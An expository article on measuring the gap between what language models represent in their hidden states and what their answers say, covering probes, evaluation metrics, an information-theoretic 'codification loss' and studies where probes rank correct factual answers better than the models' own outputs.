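# Measuring the gap between what language models internally represent and what they say

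## Hidden states, output text and probes

A language model is a computer program that takes in a question or instruction, computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and builds its answer one piece at a time. Between question and answer, it works only with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Researchers call these vectors hidden states and have found that they often carry information that never reaches the answer, such as details of a picture that nobody asked about, or the right value when the model gives a wrong one. Measuring this gap is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. The size of the gap affects how far people can rely on a model's words as an account of what it has computed, and how much information one model can pass to another in writing.

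### From question to answer

Almost all large language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for the purpose. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the computation in full. A single question is enough to follow it, and Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, supply a good one: "Is Sting a police officer?" (Sting is a singer, formerly of a band named The Police.)

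The software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model looks up a row in a large table called the embedding matrix. Each row is a vector, usually of a thousand numbers or more, so the question becomes a sequence of vectors.

These vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer makes two additions to the vector at each position. An attention block collects information from the current and earlier positions: it computes a weight for each of them and adds a weighted mixture of their (transformed) vectors. This is how the vector at the closing question mark can come to hold something about Sting. A feed-forward block then works on each position separately and adds its own result. Writing h(*l*) for the vector at one position after layer *l*,

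h(*l*) = h(*l* − 1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

A hidden state, or activation, is this vector at one layer and one token position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) unrolls the equation to show that the vector at any layer equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Nothing forces a layer to remove information it does not need. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni et al., 2026) gives this additive design as one reason why even late hidden states contain so much information irrelevant to the next word.

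After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose "yes" has a logit of 4.0 and "no" has a logit of 2.5. The logit margin between them is 1.5, so "yes" is about 4.5 times as probable as "no" (e to the power 1.5).

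A selection rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so "no" would be the result in about 18% of the draws that produce one of these two words. The chosen token goes at the end of the text, and the computation runs again for the next token until the model produces an end marker.

Token selection passes on less information than any other step in this process. A reader who sees "yes" cannot tell whether the margin was 1.5 or 15, or recover the thousands of numbers behind it. The model's attention blocks can still use the hidden states at earlier positions while it writes the rest of its answer, but a person or a second model that receives only the text has no access to them.

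### Where an observer can look

An observer can measure a model at several points, and most experiments on the gap compare two or more of them. A hidden state in a middle layer carries the most information, but reading it requires access to the model's internals. The output scores carry less but are easier to get, and Fedzechkina and colleagues note that many commercial interfaces expose the 20 highest. The emitted text carries less still, but everyone can see it. An experimenter can also give the text to a second model and record what that model does with it, which measures how much the text conveys to an actual reader rather than an ideal one.

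The model computes its scores from the final hidden state and picks its next token from those scores, so the scores and the token cannot contain more information about the question than that hidden state does. They can be easier to read, though, because a person cannot interpret a vector of four thousand numbers just by looking at it and needs a tool such as a probe.

### Training and testing a probe

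The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method and its weaknesses. Say the property is whether a statement is true. A researcher collects a thousand statements with known answers, runs each through the language model, and saves the hidden state at the last token in, for example, layer 20. The language model does not change during any of this. The researcher then fits a logistic regression to the saved vectors:

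p = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b so that p is high for true statements and low for false ones. The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe is linear because it measures how far along that direction a given state lies. Some researchers use small neural networks instead, which can detect more complicated patterns but may also compute more of the answer themselves instead of reading it from the hidden state.

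A probe's accuracy on its training statements means little, because a linear classifier with several thousand weights and only a thousand examples can nearly always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. The test has to use held-out statements. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a typical method. It trains one logistic regression per layer on 80% of the examples, with a penalty on large weights to discourage memorising, and tests it on the other 20%. One of its probes predicts how deeply nested the brackets are at each step of a puzzle, and another predicts which arithmetic operation a step of a maths solution performs.

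How the data is split also matters. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked several questions about each picture, so they put all the questions about one picture on the same side of the split. Otherwise a probe could have done well by recognising pictures from its training. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, trained a probe on every layer and chose the best layer on a separate development set. Choosing the layer by its test score would have favoured layers that scored well partly by luck.

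Researchers commonly summarise a probe's results with two numbers, accuracy and AUC. Accuracy is the share of held-out cases that the probe classifies correctly. AUC is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The two can differ for the same set of scores. In an invented example, a probe scores four true statements at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and four false ones at 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a cut-off at 0.5, it gets six of eight right, an accuracy of 75%. Pairing each true statement with each false one gives 16 pairs. The true statement scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94.

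Halving all eight scores puts every one below the cut-off, so the probe labels every statement false and accuracy drops to 50%. The AUC stays the same because halving the scores doesn't change their order. Accuracy also overstates a probe's performance when one class dominates. If 90 of 100 statements are false, a probe that gives every statement the same low score reaches 90% accuracy with an AUC of 0.5.

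Neither number means much without a baseline. Belinkov gives the hypothetical example of a probe that scores 87.8. Whether that is high depends on the number of classes, how common each class is, and what the same probe would score with random labels or with hidden states from an untrained network. Such controls change the interpretation of several results about where a model loses information between its hidden states and its answer.

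### Readable information and used information

A good score on held-out cases shows that a probe can read the property from the hidden state, but not that the model uses the property. Researchers train the probe separately, after training the model, and the model's later layers may not use the direction that the probe relies on. Barez and colleagues add that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

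To test for use, a researcher has to interfere with the computation. One method, amnesic probing, removes from the hidden state its component along the probe's direction,

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w,

and lets the model carry on from h′. If its answers get worse, the removed information probably mattered, provided the removal did not damage anything else. If they stay the same, the model may still hold a second copy elsewhere.

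Experiments of this kind have found large mismatches between what probes can read and what affects a model's prediction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the vectors at the objects' positions, but swapping those vectors for others no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, swapping the vectors changed the prediction, even though probes recovered little about the count.

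*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar test on a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with a probe for truth. The experimenters used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into a large set of simpler features. They ranked the features once by alignment with the probe and once by influence on the model's behaviour, and the rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing an equal number that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

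To measure the gap between hidden state and text, it is enough to show that a probe can read information from the hidden state that the text leaves out. The stronger claim that a model "knew" something and withheld it also requires evidence that the model used that information.

### Omission, contradiction and absence

An answer may lack a piece of information because the hidden state contained it but the text omitted it, because the text gave something different from what the hidden state contained, or because the hidden state never contained it. The output can look the same in all three cases, but each requires different evidence.

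Omission is the easiest kind of gap to demonstrate. Fedzechkina and colleagues showed models computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects and asked for a one-word answer on whether a particular object, such as a gray rubber cube, was present. With the model Qwen3-VL-8B, a linear probe on the best layer estimated how many other objects the scene contained with an average error of 0.60, compared with 2.00 for a baseline without access to the model. Estimates from the scores for "yes" and "no" alone had an error of 1.78, so most of this information was lost before the model produced a word. The question didn't call for the number of objects, so omission is not a fault in itself, and any measure of the gap has to specify which information it covers.

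It is more troubling when a model's output contradicts information in its hidden states. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models prompts that assign a word to one key, insert filler, assign another word to a second key, insert more filler, and then ask for the first word. On trials with filler stretches of 256 tokens where Qwen2.5-3B answered with a wrong word from the list of candidates, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. Someone reading the prompt could have done better still, since it contained the right word, but the experiment shows that the failure occurred after the information had reached the last hidden state.

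Contradictions about facts of the world are harder to interpret. On the question about Sting, the model in Liu and colleagues' example gave a high probability to "yes", while a probe on its hidden states favoured "no". Across three sets of questions and two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, probes were always more accurate than the models' own answers, by anywhere from under one percentage point to about 20. In most disagreements, however, either the probe or the model had low confidence. Cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were rare on two of the three sets. The comparison also favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled examples of the task and the model was not. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT2-XL such training, its answers were more accurate than the probe's on two of the three sets, so some of the apparent contradiction comes from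 this difference in training.

The hardest claim to establish is that a model does not represent a piece of information. A linear probe could fail on every layer because the information is missing, or because the model stores it in a form the probe cannot detect. Barez and colleagues list inferring absence from low accuracy among the improper uses of probing.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) instead use models' behaviour to test what they encode. They gave 13 models the opening of a Wikipedia passage and tested whether each could supply the next fact, either by completing the sentence or by answering a direct question. If a model usually could, they counted the fact as encoded in its parameters, the numbers set during training. By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall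 25–33% of the facts when the questions came without the passage. Missing knowledge therefore explains few of these models' errors on such facts.

A fact can be in a model's parameters and still fail to enter the hidden state while the model processes a particular question, and a behavioural test cannot show whether it did. If the fact never entered the hidden state, it was not lost when the model put that state into words. A measure of codification loss, the information lost in that step, must therefore exclude such failures.

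## Defining the loss when a hidden state is put into words

In economics, codification means putting knowledge into a form that other people can store, copy and use, such as a manual or a blueprint. Economists have long studied how much of a skilled worker's or a company's knowledge codification preserves. Their work offers useful distinctions for describing the gap between hidden states and text, but no unit for measuring it. Information theory has a unit, the bit, but the standard theory gives misleading results for language models and needs to be adjusted.

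### Tacit knowledge and codebooks

Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". He had given examples a few years earlier in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962). People can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how they keep their balance. They also recognise a friend at a glance, though any description they could give would fit millions of other people. The British police of the time had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the picture was still only one clue among others.

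Teachers do pass on skills through instructions, but Polanyi argued that this works only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to fill the gap the instructions leave. In doing so, the pupil discovers what the teacher could not put into words. How much a message conveys therefore depends on its reader as well as its writer.

Business researchers applied the idea to companies. In *Knowledge of the Firm, Combinative Capabilities, and the Replication of Technology*, Kogut and Zander (1992) argued that firms share and transfer knowledge better than markets do, and that much of this knowledge lies in how their members work together. They tested a related claim in a study reprinted as *Knowledge of the firm and the evolutionary theory of the multinational corporation* (Kogut and Zander, 2003). Engineers answered questionnaires about 35 Swedish innovations. The makers of these innovations had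 transferred the ability to manufacture them to other countries 82 times, half to wholly owned subsidiaries and half to joint ventures, licensees and other partners.

One scale in the questionnaire measured codifiability, the extent to which documents captured the knowledge. The less codifiable a technology was, the more often it went to a subsidiary, and in the fitted model, raising codifiability by one standard deviation roughly halves the odds of such a transfer. Kogut and Zander attribute this to people in the same firm sharing codes and assumptions, so that they need less documentation. They had no detailed data on the recipients, so the result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it directly.

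By 2000, some economists thought their colleagues were calling any knowledge tacit if nobody had written it down. Cowan, David and Foray (2000) tried to make the terms more precise in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*. According to Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, they divided knowledge into what people have already articulated, what they could articulate but have not, and what nobody can articulate. They set the last kind aside as "not very interesting" and concentrated on knowledge that people could write down. In their view, whether anyone writes it down depends on the costs and benefits.

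Their analysis relies on a codebook, a shared dictionary that readers use to decode a message. A group of scientists may know its codebook so well that nobody mentions it, and an outsider may then wrongly conclude that their knowledge cannot be written down. A document that is clear to one reader can be meaningless to another. Kimble doubts that anyone can draw a firm line between codified and tacit knowledge because, as Polanyi held, a reader needs tacit knowledge to understand any document.

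### What carries over to language models

The distinction between unwritten and unwritable knowledge is useful for models too. A model that answers "yes" to a question about a gray cube could have used a few more words to say how many other objects were in the picture. Other contents of its hidden state may have no short equivalent in English. The codebook also matters for models, because a second model or a person can use a message only by drawing on what they already know.

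Unwritable knowledge means something different for a model, because a hidden state is a finite list of numbers. A computer can print every digit, and an identical model could load the numbers and continue the computation, but the printout would be useless to most readers.

Budding (2025) draws a similar distinction in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* She argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, meaning rules that are not explicitly represented in the system but that describe internal structures that cause its behaviour. Some of these structures may be interpretable with effort, while others might have no meaningful description even in principle. Budding adds that whether a structure can be described depends partly on the concepts available to the person describing it, so one that can't be described in everyday English may have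 a description in technical language.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) takes a more pessimistic position, arguing that the obstacle to writing down tacit knowledge is structural, so a longer description would not overcome it. Its evidence is the failure of expert systems, which engineers built over decades from rules supplied by human experts. Those failures show that the experts' rules were inadequate, but not that every possible description would be. A measure of loss should therefore leave open whether an adequate description exists.

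Some of the economics does not apply to language models. A company can decide whether a manual is worth its cost, but what a model puts in its answers depends largely on its training and instructions. Human skills also last for years, which makes them more like a model's parameters than a hidden state computed for one prompt. The most helpful difference is that researchers can record a hidden state and test what it contains, whereas Kogut and Zander had to ask engineers how well documents captured their knowledge.

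The loss from putting a hidden state into words does not include knowledge that never reached the model. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes an argument by Collins and Thorne that scientists decide which papers to take seriously partly through knowledge formed in conversation within small expert groups, and that language models cannot currently access this knowledge. If so, a model's answers will lack it even when nothing is lost in putting the hidden state into words.

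### How much a token and a hidden state can hold

The simplest way to measure the gap is to compare storage capacities. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of methods for passing internal vectors between models, makes this comparison. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of *N* tokens conveys at most log₂ *N* bits, which is 15 to 17 bits for vocabularies of about 33,000 to 131,000 tokens. A hidden state often consists of 4,096 numbers or more, and Liu puts its raw capacity at over 40,000 bits. That figure is conservative, because 4,096 numbers at the 32 bits each that Liu assumes take up 131,072 bits. By either figure, the hidden state can store thousands of times as much as the token.

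Longer messages narrow the difference. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 64 tokens from a vocabulary of about 150,000 can carry at most about 1,101 bits. At that rate, a message would need about 7,600 tokens to match the capacity of one 131,072-bit hidden state. Real text carries much less than the maximum because a reader can often guess the next word. An answer limited to "yes" or "no" carries at most one bit, however large the vocabulary is.

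The figure for the hidden state is also a maximum. It counts the last bit of every number, even if changing that bit would not affect anything the model does. Peng and colleagues note that a vector's effective capacity depends on its numerical precision and on how well the receiver can interpret it. Subtracting 17 from 131,072 therefore gives the difference between two storage limits, not the amount of knowledge lost.

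### What Shannon information leaves out

Information theory, which the engineer Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, starts from uncertainty about a particular question. Let *Y* be the answer to that question, the target. Its entropy, in bits, is

H(*Y*) = − Σ p(*y*) log₂ p(*y*),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. A fact that is equally likely to be true or false has an entropy of one bit. The information that a signal *X* provides about *Y* is the amount by which seeing *X* reduces this uncertainty:

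I(*Y*; *X*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *X*).

A signal can provide at most one bit about a yes/no fact, so a message can lose at most one bit about it. Nearly all of the 131,072 bits in the hidden state concern other questions.

Let *S* be the hidden state and *M* the message. If the model produces the message from the state alone, perhaps with some random choices, the data-processing inequality applies:

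I(*Y*; *M*) ≤ I(*Y*; *S*).

Processing a signal cannot add information about *Y*. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, apply this principle to models that may answer only "yes" or "no". The best possible prediction of *Y* from the logit margin is no better than the best from the final hidden state, and the best from the answer is no better than the best from the margin.

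The condition that the message depends on the state alone matters for longer messages, because attention to other positions can add information that one selected vector lacks. The inequality then holds for all the contributing states taken together, but not necessarily for the one vector a researcher has probed.

A more serious difficulty is that a model's hidden states follow from its prompt and its weights (its parameters). Anyone who has both can recompute every state exactly. For an observer with unlimited computing power, a hidden state therefore adds no Shannon information to the prompt and weights:

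I(*Y*; *S* | prompt, weights) = 0.

The message also adds no information, so by this measure the loss is zero even if the model writes nothing. This result is correct but has no practical use, because no real reader works out a model's hidden states by hand. A useful measure has to account for the observer's limits.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) propose such a measure in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. To illustrate the problem, they give the example of intercepted messages written in code. In Shannon's terms, the messages may contain full information about an opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but an analyst who cannot break the code learns nothing from them.

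Their definition begins with a class of predictors, 𝒱, which stands for what an observer is able to compute. It might contain all linear probes, or all the versions of a certain language model that further training could produce. Each predictor *f* looks at a signal *x* and assigns a probability to every possible value of *Y*. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value, which is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9 and 3.32 bits for a probability of 0.1. The remaining uncertainty is the average penalty of the best predictor in the class:

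H_𝒱(*Y* | *X*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*) over all *f* in 𝒱.

Usable information is the reduction in this penalty compared with the best prediction made without the signal:

I_𝒱(*X* → *Y*) = H_𝒱(*Y*) − H_𝒱(*Y* | *X*).

If the class contains every function, usable information equals Shannon information. With linear predictors and a fixed Gaussian error, it equals the share of variance explained multiplied by the total variance. This links it to the reconstruction scores researchers use when translating hidden states into English and back. Xu and colleagues also require that an observer who ignores the signal can still make any forecast that a predictor in the class could make. This guarantees that usable information is never negative, because a useless signal can't make the best available prediction worse.

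The guarantee applies to the average over all cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the value can be negative on a single case, because a signal can be misleading. An estimate from a limited sample can also be negative if the probe has learned accidental patterns from its training examples. Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the estimation error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the limit takes about four times as much data.

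### The codification loss

Usable information makes it possible to compare a hidden state with a message about the same question. The comparison also has to allow for what the receiver already knows, which may include the prompt, general knowledge and earlier messages. Let *B* stand for this background. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes a conditional form of usable information that subtracts what an observer can already predict from such background. With it, the codification loss for a target *Y* is

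loss(*Y*) = I_𝒱(*S* → *Y* | *B*) − I_𝒱(*M* → *Y* | *B*).

The first term is the information about *Y* that an observer can use from the sender's hidden state, beyond the background. The second is the information that an observer can use from the message, again beyond the background. Both terms start from the same uncertainty, which cancels out and leaves

loss(*Y*) = H_𝒱(*Y* | *M*, *B*) − H_𝒱(*Y* | *S*, *B*).

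In words, the loss is the extra uncertainty about *Y* that remains for someone who has the message instead of the hidden state.

The formula excludes facts that never enter the hidden state, because the first term is small for them. The background term matters in cases like the wrong words in Karim and colleagues' experiments. A receiver who sees only the answer misses the right word, but the loss is close to zero if the receiver also has the prompt.

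A small invented example shows how the calculation works. The target is whether a statement is true, half of the statements are true, and the background gives no clue. An observer with access to the hidden state is right 90% of the time, equally often for true and false statements, and assigns a probability of 0.9 to its choice every time. Its average penalty is

0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits.

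Without any signal the penalty would be one bit, so the state provides 0.53 bits of usable information. From the message, an observer is right 80% of the time and assigns a probability of 0.8 to each choice. The penalties are now 0.32 bits for a right choice and 2.32 for a wrong one, for an average of 0.72. The message therefore provides 0.28 bits, and the codification loss is

0.53 − 0.28 = 0.25 bits.

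Accuracy has fallen by only ten percentage points, but nearly half of the usable information has been lost. The information lost in a ten-point drop depends on the starting accuracy. Under the same assumptions, a drop from 100% to 90% would lose 0.47 bits, while a drop from 60% to 50% would lose only 0.03.

These figures depend on confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose the observer of the hidden state is always right on half of the statements and right 80% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 90%, but if its confidence matches its accuracy on each half, it has 0.64 bits of usable information instead of 0.53. An overconfident probe that assigns a probability of 0.99 to every choice but is right 90% of the time scores only 0.32 bits until someone corrects its confidence. Villuri and colleagues define what a model knows and what it expresses in terms of usable information,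 but they estimate both with AUC, which ignores confidence, so their differences in AUC cannot be converted into bits.

### How the result depends on the target and the observer

The codification loss between a state and a message depends on the target. In the invented example, the loss was 0.25 bits for the truth of the statement. If the target were the language of the question, and the model always replied in that language, the loss would be zero. If the target were the number of objects in a picture, and the answer were only "yes", the loss could be large. Some studies estimate the mutual information between a whole document and its summary, which avoids choosing a target but doesn't distinguish trivial details from important ones.

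The loss can depend just as much on the observer. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state are each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and a statement is true exactly when the two numbers match. A logistic regression on these numbers can do no better than give every statement a probability of 0.5, so it gets zero bits from the state. A small neural network can learn to compare the numbers, so it gets the full bit. If a reader gets 0.28 bits from the message, the codification loss is 0.72 bits with the network as the observer of the state and −0.28 bits with the logistic regression.

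This dependence makes it hard to compare the two sides fairly. In practice, 𝒱 has to include one kind of predictor for states and another for messages, because a linear probe cannot process English and a person cannot interpret a vector. The measured loss grows with a stronger probe and shrinks with a stronger reader of the text. Training only the probe on labelled examples also biases the result, as it did in Liu and colleagues' comparison. For a fair experiment, researchers would give both observers the same background and labelled examples, and report how the measured loss changes as each observer becomes more capable.

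A negative loss need not come from a weak probe. Xu and colleagues point out that decrypting a message increases the information a reader can use, although it adds no Shannon information. *Data Checklist* explains that this is consistent with the data-processing inequality because processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any. Models do something similar when they write out a calculation. Suppose a prompt asks whether the tens digit of 47 × 86 is even. Just after the question, the hidden states may contain both factors but not yet their product, and a linear probe trained on many such questions might be right 60% of the time, which provides 0.03 bits. If the model then correctly works through the multiplication and writes 4,042, any reader can see that the digit is even. If the working is always correct, the message provides a full bit, and the loss is −0.97 bits.

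The result would be different for a hidden state recorded after the multiplication, when a probe might read the digit as easily as a person reads it on the page. An experimenter therefore has to specify when the state was recorded and from which layer. Averaging over many targets can also hide losses. A model might write its final number clearly but leave out its uncertainty about one step, and the gain on the number would offset the loss on the uncertainty.

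## Factual knowledge that models can rank correctly but do not state

Short factual questions, such as who wrote a particular book, suit this kind of measurement. Researchers can look up the right answer, and it is so short that brevity would not explain why a model left it out. Starting in 2022, several groups found that probes could separate true statements from false ones more accurately than the models' own answers did. Gekhman and colleagues then precisely defined hidden knowledge and measured it in three models.

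### Early probes for truth

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe without telling it which statements were true. They turned each question with two possible answers into a pair of statements, one per answer, and recorded a hidden state for each. From every "yes" state they subtracted the average "yes" state, and they did the same for "no", so that the probe could not simply detect the last word. The probe assigned the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimised

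[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term pushes the two probabilities towards a sum of one, because exactly one of the statements is true. The second term stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to both.

Over ten datasets and five models, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy and the models' own answers 62.8%. Burns and colleagues closed about half of that gap without using hidden states. They moved the cut-off between the two answers so that each model chose them equally often, which raised the models' accuracy to 67.2%. The scoring also favored the probe. Nothing in its training shows which end of its scale means "true", so the experimenters counted whichever reading scored higher. The probe's best result came from misleading prompts. When a series of wrongly answered questions preceded the real one, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from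 82.1% to 83.8%. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) raises the more basic objection that the most prominent feature that fits the training rule may not be knowledge.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 statements on six topics, each labeled true or false. They trained a small neural network on the hidden states for five of the topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave only 54%. The same classifier scored 54% on vectors from BERT, an older language model, so the wording of the statements provided little information about whether they were true.

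However, many of the false statements were absurd. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) cites "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a classifier might reject just because no one writes such things. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applied such classifiers to altered versions of test statements and concluded that the representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance.

Azaria and Mitchell also explained how a model could produce a sentence that its own hidden states represent as false. A model commits to one token at a time, so it can start a sentence that has few true endings. For example, "Pluto is the smallest" is a natural opening because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but GPT-4 continued it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is wrong. A wrong phrasing can also be more probable than any single correct one when the probability of a correct answer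 is split among many phrasings.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) reported that a model can encode the right answer while generating a wrong one, and used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers. However, Liu and colleagues had earlier found that when a probe and a model's answer disagree, one of the two is usually uncertain. Most disagreements are therefore poor evidence that the model firmly holds a fact it does not state.

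These probes mostly judged one statement or answer at a time. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a model may represent that "Sydney" is a doubtful answer for Australia's capital (an invented example) without representing that the answer is Canberra. Their definition therefore requires more than recognizing that a single answer is doubtful.

### Ranking every plausible answer

Take one question and a set of candidate answers, some correct and some not. A scoring method gives each candidate a number. Pair every correct candidate with every incorrect one, and

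K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs.

A tie counts as a failure. Scoring at random gives a K of about 0.5. The stricter measure K\* is 1 if K equals 1 and 0 otherwise, so its average across questions is the share for which the method ranks the answers perfectly.

K resembles AUC, but it compares only answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty cancels out. AUC usually pools all the questions in a dataset, so a probe can score well by detecting which questions are easy.

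The definition makes knowledge relative to the scoring method. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some score computed from its hidden states gives a higher average K than every score computed from its output probabilities, by a statistically reliable margin. Gekhman and colleagues tested three scores of the second kind:

- P(a|q), the probability that the model generates answer a to question q, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
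- P_norm(a|q), the geometric mean of those token probabilities, which removes the penalty on long answers.
- P(True), for which the experimenters show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and record the probability of the reply that stands for "correct".

They also tried asking models to state a confidence score in words, but this worked poorly.

A linear probe produced the score from hidden states. The model read the question followed by a candidate answer, and the probe estimated from the resulting hidden state whether the candidate was correct. The experimenters trained the probe on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. For each question, they used the correct answer as the positive example. To get a negative example, they sampled answers at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, until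 one was wrong.

This restriction is meant to stop the probe from learning to recognise familiar questions instead of correct answers. That might happen if it were trained on an ordinary mixture, because right answers come mostly from questions the model can answer and wrong answers from questions it cannot.

### The experiment

Gekhman and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B about 1,700 questions each. The questions covered four relations, chosen because each has one clear answer that is hard to guess: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. For each question, they collected the greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers, then added the reference answer if it was missing, as it was for 64% of the questions.

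A fourth model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged which candidates were correct. The experimenters checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand and estimated its accuracy at over 99%. That figure slightly overstates the judge's reliability, because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1. On questions about manufacturers, about 9% of the answers it accepted were wrong. One such mistake can change K\* from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, which is why the main results use K.

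One question shows how far the scores can diverge: "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave these scores to the six candidates:

| Candidate | Correct? | P(a\|q) | P_norm(a\|q) | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
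| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct and four incorrect candidates make eight pairs, and K is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Under P(a|q), "Volvo" scores higher than every incorrect answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. Correcting for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which lowers K to 2/8. Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three incorrect answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" scores higher than two, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, so K is 1.

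This perfect score is weak evidence that the probe ranks answers well. The probe gives its top candidate, "Volvo Buses", a probability of only 0.465, so it would reject all six candidates at a cut-off of 0.5, and "Volvo" leads "BMW Group" by only 0.015. A random order would have a 1 in 15 chance of putting the two correct answers first, and a rule that prefers answers sharing a word with the question would always do so here. The example shows how the score is calculated, but only the averages can indicate whether the probe has an advantage.

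### What the three models showed

The probe had a higher average K than the best output-based score for all four relations in all three models, and all 12 differences were statistically significant. The average gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These percentages are relative, so if the best output-based score had a K of 0.50, a 40% gap would put the probe at 0.70.

The calculation leaves out the roughly 8% of questions for which every sampled answer was correct. Gekhman and colleagues mention that they could have given these questions a K of 1 instead. In the example above, that would change the two averages to 0.54 and 0.72 and shrink the gap to 34%.

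For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The share is 7.2% under a stricter count, which includes only questions where no correct answer appeared in any wording and the reference answer had a probability below 1%. Chance explains little of this. The spouse questions had about 315,000 candidates across the three models, or more than 200 per question, and a random score would rank one right answer above 200 wrong ones about once in 200 tries. Some questions had far fewer candidates than average, which makes a lucky ranking more likely.

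Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose an answer from the 1,000 samples:

| Method of choosing | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Highest P(a\|q) | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, reference answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |

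Using the probe to choose among candidate answers raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on average, a relative gain of 12%. The larger gain in the last row isn't achievable in practice, because it requires someone to add the correct answer to the candidates.

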